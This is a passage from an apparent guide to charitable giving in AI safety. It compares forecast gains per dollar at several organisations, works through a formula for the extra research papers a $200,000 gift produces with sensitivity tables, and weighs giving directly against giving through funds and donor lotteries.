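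The last column shows the gain from a full gift divided by the size of the gift, which changes the order considerably. ControlAI has the largest total gain, but AI Safety Camp gains more than six times as much per dollar. The forecasts also show diminishing returns at ControlAI, where the first $250,000 adds 15 points and the next $750,000 adds 16.

Timaeus's gain of only three points from $589,000 has at least three possible explanations. Other funders may be likely to pay if this donor doesn't. Two outside groups may be about as likely to adopt Timaeus's methods if it keeps its existing budget. Or the money may mainly raise the number of adopters from, say, four to eight, which a donor would regard as a success but which wouldn't affect the forecast, because it covers only whether there are at least two.

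The results also differ in value, so nobody can rank the organisations by comparing percentages. A legislator's signature is hardly the same kind of benefit as a research group's use of a new method. The tool read an average of 39 pages per proposal and did not contact the applicants. FutureSearch warned that the method gives too little attention to red flags that barely affect the chosen result. The author works for FutureSearch. Most of these forecasts probably can't be checked until 2028, and until then a difference of three percentage points could easily be error.

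### Questions for the group

A donor can talk to the group to learn some things that these methods miss. Each question below helps estimate one or two factors in the formula for extra papers.

| Question | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| What will you do next year if this gift doesn't come? | Displacement (f) and the share spent on extra work (s) |
| Which post or purchase comes next, when could it start, and what would it cost in full? | Cost of a researcher-year (c) and s |
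| Who else is considering paying for it, and when will they decide? | f |
| What did your last few hires produce, and what happened to their colleagues' output? | Papers added per researcher-year (m) |

The donor will get more useful answers by asking for two budgets, one with the gift and one without it, before naming a sum. If both budgets include the same staff positions, the gift will probably go into reserves or replace someone else's money. The donor can then ask the other funders the same questions.

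A donor can also ask why nobody has paid for the post already. Mowshowitz points out that the best easily visible opportunities have probably found funding, so those that remain are worse on average than they look. A donor who knows why an opportunity is still unfunded can avoid this problem. For example, a donor who used to work with a young professor may know that the professor does excellent work and has never applied to a large funder.

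### A $200,000 gift to a university group

Suppose a donor offers $200,000 to the invented university group, which spends $2 million a year on 20 papers. Its average cost is $100,000 per paper, close to the $104,000 calculated for CHAI in 2021. The formula is

**extra papers = D × (1 − f) × s ÷ c × m**

with D at $200,000. The next table gives three values for each factor. s counts spending within three years.

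| Factor | Unfavourable | Central | Favourable | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, displaced share | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | All guesses. f is near zero just after a main funder has committed its money |
| s, share spent on extra research | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | All guesses. MATS spent 46% of its 2024 income in the same year |
| c, cost of a postdoc-year | $146,000 | $120,000 | $102,000 | University of California pay and benefits, an assumed $10,000 for computing and travel, and illustrative overhead |
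| m, papers per extra postdoc-year | 0.5 | 1.15 | 2 | The central value applies the British biologists' ratio to this group, the favourable one is its current average per researcher, and the unfavourable one is a guess |

With the central values, other funders withdraw $60,000 and the group's budget rises by $140,000. The group spends $112,000 of this on extra research, which pays for 0.93 of a postdoc-year. At 1.15 papers per postdoc-year, the gift adds 1.07 papers and costs the donor about $186,000 per paper, almost twice the group's average cost.

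The difference arises mainly because 44% of the gift does not lead to extra research at this group within three years. The extra postdoc matters less, since dividing c by m gives $104,000, which is about what the group pays for an average paper. Some of the 44% still does good. If the other funders spend their $60,000 at a second group where a paper costs $160,000, they add 0.375 of a paper, and the cost to the donor falls to about $138,000 per paper.

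The gift adds 3.9 papers at $51,000 each if every factor takes its favourable value, and a tenth of a paper, at $1.95 million per paper, if every factor takes its unfavourable value. Neither outcome is likely, since four separate estimates would all have to be wrong in the same direction. The following table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Factor changed | Cost per extra paper if unfavourable | If favourable | Ratio |
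|---|---|---|---|
| m | $429,000 | $107,000 | 4.0 |
| f | $435,000 | $130,000 | 3.3 |
| s | $298,000 | $149,000 | 2.0 |
| c | $227,000 | $158,000 | 1.4 |

The estimate is most sensitive to how much the new postdoc adds to the group, followed closely by displacement. It is least sensitive to the cost of a postdoc, which has the strongest evidence. This ranking depends on the range used for each input, and the widest ranges are largely guesses.

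That changes if the postdoc trains or tests large models and the gift has to cover the computing. If computing costs the $16,000 a month that MATS allows its technical fellows, a postdoc-year costs about $294,000, even with only a 5% fee on the gift. The central estimate then falls to 0.44 papers, at about $457,000 each.

Rough probabilities can be used to estimate how likely the gift is to beat the group's average. If the factors are independent, and each has a one-in-two chance of taking its central value and a one-in-four chance of taking each of the other two, the gift adds 1.05 papers on average and has about a 9% chance of producing papers for less than $100,000 each. In reality the factors are connected. For example, a group with ample money is likely to have both a high f and a low s, which makes very poor results more common than they would be if the factors were independent.

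A conversation with the group's director could change the estimate more than any further calculation. Suppose the director says that the group's main grant will last two more years and will not change, and that a strong candidate will accept a post in January if there is funding. Then f is 0, s is 1, and the gift adds 1.9 papers at about $104,000 each. If the director instead says that a foundation will decide next month whether to fund the same post, f might be 0.7 or higher, and the donor should wait for the decision or offer to pay for something else.

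Conversations won't settle the value of m, because a few recent hires are too small a sample. A wide range for m is usually better than a precise number chosen just to fill in the formula.

The group also cannot hire 0.93 of a postdoc. Even with only a 5% fee, a two-year post costs slightly more than the whole gift, so the group will need other money before it can offer a normal contract.

### When to give through a fund

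This kind of research takes about as long for a small gift as for a large one. Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026 that uses the same kind of curves as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommends that donors spend about 50 hours if they choose organisations directly and about 10 hours if they choose evaluators to follow. Donors who already have an evaluator they trust may need only two or three hours.

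If a donor values an hour at $50, then 50 hours of research cost $2,500. That is 1.25% of a $200,000 gift, so the research pays for itself if it makes the gift slightly more useful. For a $5,000 gift, the research would have to make it 50% more useful, and few donors can expect to do that much better than a competent fund. A fund is therefore the better choice for most people giving a few thousand dollars, unless they already know something the fund's managers don't. Mowshowitz also thinks organisations that pass money on to others are a reasonable choice for people who give small sums and don't want to do much research.

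A fund can also combine small gifts. Seven gifts of $5,000 would have covered an average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022–23. And a fund compares hundreds of applications, including many from people who never make a public appeal.

A donor who gives through a fund should still ask what the fund would do with slightly more money, and look at grants it narrowly approved or rejected instead of its most famous successes. The fund's other donors can also respond to the gift. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $2 for every $1 from other donors, so a $5,000 gift brought in $15,000 in total. The fund told donors to give elsewhere if they thought the next dollar would do more good at another organisation by more than a certain factor. That factor was between one and three, depending on what the donor thought Open Philanthropy's matching money would otherwise achieve.

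Fees matter less than how well the grants are chosen. Lightcone Commons charges 5% on top of each grant, of which the evaluator receives 2%. The fee on a $200,000 grant is $10,000, or about a month of a postdoc's time. Since evaluators earn more when donors give more, they have a small financial reason to recommend spending over waiting. The platform accepts anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year, so most small donors can't use it directly.

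A donor lottery offers small donors another option. If forty people each put in $5,000, a random draw picks one of them to decide where all $200,000 goes. Each person has a one-in-forty chance of winning, so on average each still directs $5,000, but only the winner needs to spend 50 hours on research. But as Jeff Kaufman notes in *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?*, the organisation running the lottery has to approve the donation, which can rule out grants to individuals, investments in companies and anything that might attract bad publicity.

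Direct giving makes most sense for a small donor with local knowledge. Someone who works in a university department may know that a doctoral student needs $3,000 of computing to finish a paper, and that no existing grant will pay for it. A large foundation would probably never hear of the need, but the donor can find out within a week whether the money would make a difference.
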